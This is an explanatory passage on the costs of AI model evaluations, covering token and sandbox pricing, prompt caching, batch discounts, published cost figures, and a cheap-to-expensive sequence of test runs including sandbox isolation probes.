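Some programs, such as working malware, are too dangerous to publish. The evaluators can instead give them to a trusted auditor and publish a hash of each file, so the auditor can confirm that the files are unchanged.

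With this information, another team can compare a new result with the original. Suppose the original report gives an unsafe rate of 20% from five attempts at each of the 100 tasks, and a second team gets 26% using the same procedure. The six-point difference is more than four times the 1.4 points expected from chance, so the second team should look for a changed model, setting or package, starting with the tasks whose verdicts differ most.

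## What does each mode cost, and in what order should they be run?

For the same number of attempts, a live run can cost anything from a few dollars to many thousands. The cost of an evaluation is roughly

cost = *n* × *K* × (*I* × *a* + *O* × *b* + *S* × *c*) + *L*

As before, *n* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of attempts per task. In each attempt the model reads *I* input tokens at price *a* and writes *O* output tokens at price *b*, and the program uses *S* hours of sandbox time at price *c*. *L* is the labour of building and maintaining the evaluation.

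A stub removes the two token terms. Sandbox time remains if the executor actually runs the prepared programs, and labour increases because somebody has to write and maintain those programs.

The formula leaves out the scorer, which is cheap if it is an ordinary program but can be expensive if it is a language model. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a model grades the result. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model calls, and grading it costs $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a larger one. A stub generator doesn't remove the grading cost unless evaluators also replace the judge.

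### Two cases at current prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks with five attempts each.

| | Single answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Input cost per attempt | $0.004 | $8 |
| Output cost per attempt | $0.04 | $1 |
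| Token cost of 500 attempts | $22 | $4,500 |

The agent's input is so large because the harness resends the whole conversation with every call. If each call adds 2,500 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 40 calls, but the model has processed about 2 million input tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the total input.

Sandbox time adds little in either case. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* prices the company's default sandbox, which has two virtual processors and 512 MiB of memory, at about $0.109 an hour. If each file-saving attempt needs 30 seconds, 500 of them cost about 45 cents. If each agent needs an hour, 500 cost about $54, or 1% of the token bill. Modal, another cloud company, charges about $0.154 an hour for a sandbox of similar size with its processor fully busy, so sandbox time for the 500 agents would cost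 $77.

An agent's sandbox is idle for much of that hour, waiting for the model to reply. The package described in PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* creates a fresh sandbox for each attempt and keeps it until the attempt ends. E2B charges for the processors it has allocated, busy or not, while Modal charges for use, with a minimum. Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025) announced a switch from charging for allocation to charging for use. In its example, a sandbox uses a fifth of one virtual processor for an hour, and the processor charge falls from 7.2 cents to about 1.4 cents.

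### Caching and batch discounts

Prompt caching can cut an agent's bill by more than three quarters. The provider keeps a processed copy of the conversation so far and charges much less to reuse it on the next call than to process the text again. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, $8 to store it for an hour, and $0.20 to read it back. In the 40-call example, about 100,000 tokens enter the cache once, which costs $0.50, and later calls read back about 1.9 million tokens for $0.38. With $1 of output, an attempt costs $1.88 instead of $9, and 500 attempts cost $940 instead of $4,500.

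The saving disappears if the agent is slow. When a command takes longer than five minutes, the stored copy expires, and you pay to store the entire conversation again on the next call. If this happened before every call, the input would cost $10 per attempt, compared with $8 without caching. Inspect turns caching on by default for Claude models and switches an attempt to one-hour storage after the first gap of more than five minutes. Running too many attempts at once can also cause such gaps, because calls have to queue.

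Caching saves little on single answers, since input makes up only $2 of the $22. Batch processing saves more, because Anthropic charges half price for input and output if the user can wait for the replies. This reduces the cost of the 500 answers to $11. Batching suits agents badly, because an agent's 40 calls would mean waiting for 40 batches one after another.

OpenAI's flex processing suits agents better. It offers batch prices for individual requests, but replies are slower and the service is sometimes unavailable. Inspect raises its timeout for these requests from 10 to 15 minutes. An extra hour of waiting costs 11 cents in E2B's default sandbox, far less than the discount saves. But slow replies use up an agent's time limit, so evaluators who compare two models should run both in the same mode.

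### What real evaluations have cost

The most detailed public cost figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project that runs many agents through the same harness. It reports a total cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. The average cost of one evaluation across the models ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing.

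One team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its Online Mind2Web evaluation because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The same number of tokens would cost about $5,300 with Opus 5.5. Because prices change often, evaluators should publish token counts as well as dollar costs.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calculates costs per task from the leaderboard's records. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the median was $3.26, with a range of $0.08 to $32. The $9 agent in the worked example is more expensive than most, but well within that range.

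Newer models have not made such work cheap. *Video2World* (2026) had nine coding agents build interactive simulations from 222 videos, which cost about $9,700 in model calls. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each cost about $14 per attempt and together accounted for nearly two thirds of the bill. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 per attempt. Running and scoring the results was a small part of the total cost, even though it used a graphics processor. It took 286 hours, which would cost about $570 at Modal's basic rate for that chip.

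The agent program around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), a DeepSeek model used the equivalent of 0.35 million full-price tokens per task with one agent program and 1.69 million with another. The second combination was the most expensive of the nine tested and scored the worst. Cost and score showed no clear relation across the nine. The study's 1,755 attempts used 8.13 billion tokens but were billed as 1.38 billion, presumably because most of the input came from a cache.

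Next year's run may not be cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Repeating an old evaluation on an equally capable model therefore gets cheaper, but safety evaluations usually test the newest model, so the rising cost is a better guide to their budgets. These data come from question sets and software repair, and may not describe long agent runs well.

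### Savings that change the result

The easiest way to save money is to limit the tokens an agent may use, but in a test for dangerous abilities this can hide the abilities evaluators are looking for. In the cyber tests described in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. At an 80% success rate, the leading models could complete tasks that take humans about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when limited to 50 million.

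At $4 per million input tokens without caching, 2.5 million tokens cost $10 and 50 million cost $200, so 500 attempts that reach the higher limit would cost $100,000. AISI runs models at several token budgets and keeps the very large budgets for the hardest tasks, which seems a sensible compromise. A high limit wastes money where more tokens no longer help, as on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

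A single run with a high limit can also provide results for lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes security tests in Inspect that limit each run mainly by its cost in dollars. The agents don't know their budget, so the researchers can count how many tasks an agent had solved by the time it had spent $1, $2 or any other amount up to the limit. This might not work if the agents knew their budget, because they could work differently under a smaller one.

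Evaluators can also run fewer tasks. Ndzomga suggests keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of a benchmark and largely preserves the ranking of agents, but not their scores. This makes the method good for choosing between models but poor for estimating risk. If other models had similar unsafe rates on each task to the model in the earlier 100-task example, the filter would keep only the 20 tasks on which that model wrote unsafe code half the time, and its measured unsafe rate would be 50% instead of 20%.

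Leaving out execution saves money too. PaperBench has a cheaper version that grades the agent's code without running it. Hugging Face puts its cost at about $4,200 for 20 papers, compared with $9,500 for the full version. For the file-saving task, the saving would not be worth it, because execution costs 45 cents and shows where the file goes.

Repeated attempts multiply the token and sandbox costs. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats of the leaderboard's evaluations would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Five attempts at 100 tasks cost as much to run as one attempt at 500 tasks, and the larger set gives a more precise estimate, as the previous section explained. But somebody has to write and check the other 400 tasks, and the cost of that labour may offset the saving on repeats.

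### Five runs, from cheap to expensive

Evaluators can find most faults before they pay for the full run. The costs below are for the agent example and leave out labour.

| Run | Cost | What it may catch | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub with a simulated sandbox | Practically nothing | Crashes in the loop, wrong code extraction, wrong labels, hidden tests in the prompt | Any verdict differs from the expected one |
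| Prepared programs in the real executor | About 11 cents per sandbox-hour | Missing packages, tight limits, timeouts that don't work, leftover files | A reference solution fails, a bad program passes, or a verdict changes between repeats |
| Isolation probes | About 11 cents per sandbox-hour | An open network connection, exposed keys, shared storage | Any forbidden action succeeds |
| Cheap live model on ten tasks | About $2 | Login failures, unexpected reply formats, unusable tools, confusing instructions | The harness mishandles a reply |
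| Full live run | $940 with good caching, $4,500 without, plus $54 for sandboxes | Problems specific to the model under test, rare failures | A containment alert, too many errors, or spending far above the estimate |

The probes come before the cheap model because of safety, not price. Nobody has reviewed the programs that any live model, even a cheap one, writes, so none of them should run until the probes have passed.

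After repairing a fault, evaluators should start again from the first run, because a repair to the executor can break the scorer. The early runs use so few resources that evaluators can automate them. Inspect Evals runs its slower tests every night in a separate workflow. A broken container may therefore go unnoticed for a day, but developers don't have to wait for containers to build each time they change a line.

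For the fourth run, Inspect Evals suggests gpt-5-nano. Claude Haiku 5.5 is another possibility, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Ten agent attempts of the size in the example would cost $2.25 with Haiku 5.5 and $90 with Opus 5.5. Evaluators have no reason to economise on single answers, because ten answers from Opus 5.5 cost 44 cents and evaluators learn more from the model they intend to test.

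Ten tasks reliably reveal only common faults. If the harness mishandles 30% of replies, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one mishandled reply. If it mishandles 5%, the chance is only 40%, and raising it to 92% takes 50 attempts. Inspect Evals therefore advises contributors to begin with a few representative examples and gradually add more. Choosing representative examples matters because the first ten tasks in the file may all be of the same kind.

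Evaluators also can't learn from a cheap model how the model under test formats its code, how often it refuses, or how many tokens it uses. They can treat the first ten attempts of the full run as a second trial, reading the transcripts and using the token counts to estimate the total cost before they continue. It helps to randomize the task order beforehand, so that if the estimate exceeds the budget, the completed tasks are a fair sample of the whole set.

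A team should set its error and spending limits before the run begins. An unexpectedly high unsafe rate is a good reason to read transcripts, but not to stop the run. If the team stops only the runs with unwelcome results, the rates it publishes will be too low.

### Is a stub worth maintaining?

Prepared answers need upkeep whenever the harness or the task changes. A scripted agent is the most fragile kind of stub, because renaming one tool can break every script that uses it. Whether this upkeep is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the live run it protects costs.

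If an evaluator's time costs $60 an hour and updating the scripts after a change takes four hours, each update costs $240. A spoiled agent run costs about $4,550 without caching, so updates pay for themselves if at least one in 19 prevents a spoiled run. With good caching, a run costs about $1,000, and roughly one update in four has to prevent a spoiled run. That rate is plausible for a new harness but unlikely for a mature one with few changes.

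A stub for the file-saving task is worth writing, even though four hours of work on it would cost more than the $22 for a complete live run. Its four prepared answers are short programs that rarely need changing, and if a faulty scorer goes unnoticed, the money lost on model calls is the smallest part of the damage. Staff may spend days explaining a strange result, or publish a wrong one. Labour is the main expense anyway. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they had a shared harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At $60 an hour, that is $2,400, enough for more than 100 live runs of the file-saving task.

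If evaluators have saved the generations, correcting a fault in the scorer alone takes few model calls. If the fault is in the prompt, the tools or the sandbox, they have to pay for a new run, so they should put most of their maintenance effort into the tests that cover those parts.

Kapoor and colleagues had a fault of this kind. An agent program supplied with τ-bench included real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. An automated analysis of the logs revealed this only after they had completed the evaluations, which had cost a significant amount, and they had to exclude the results. Running the same analysis on the logs of the ten-task trial might have exposed the leak before the expensive runs began. A mock that records prompts could also have caught it, but only if somebody had thought to compare the examples with the task list.
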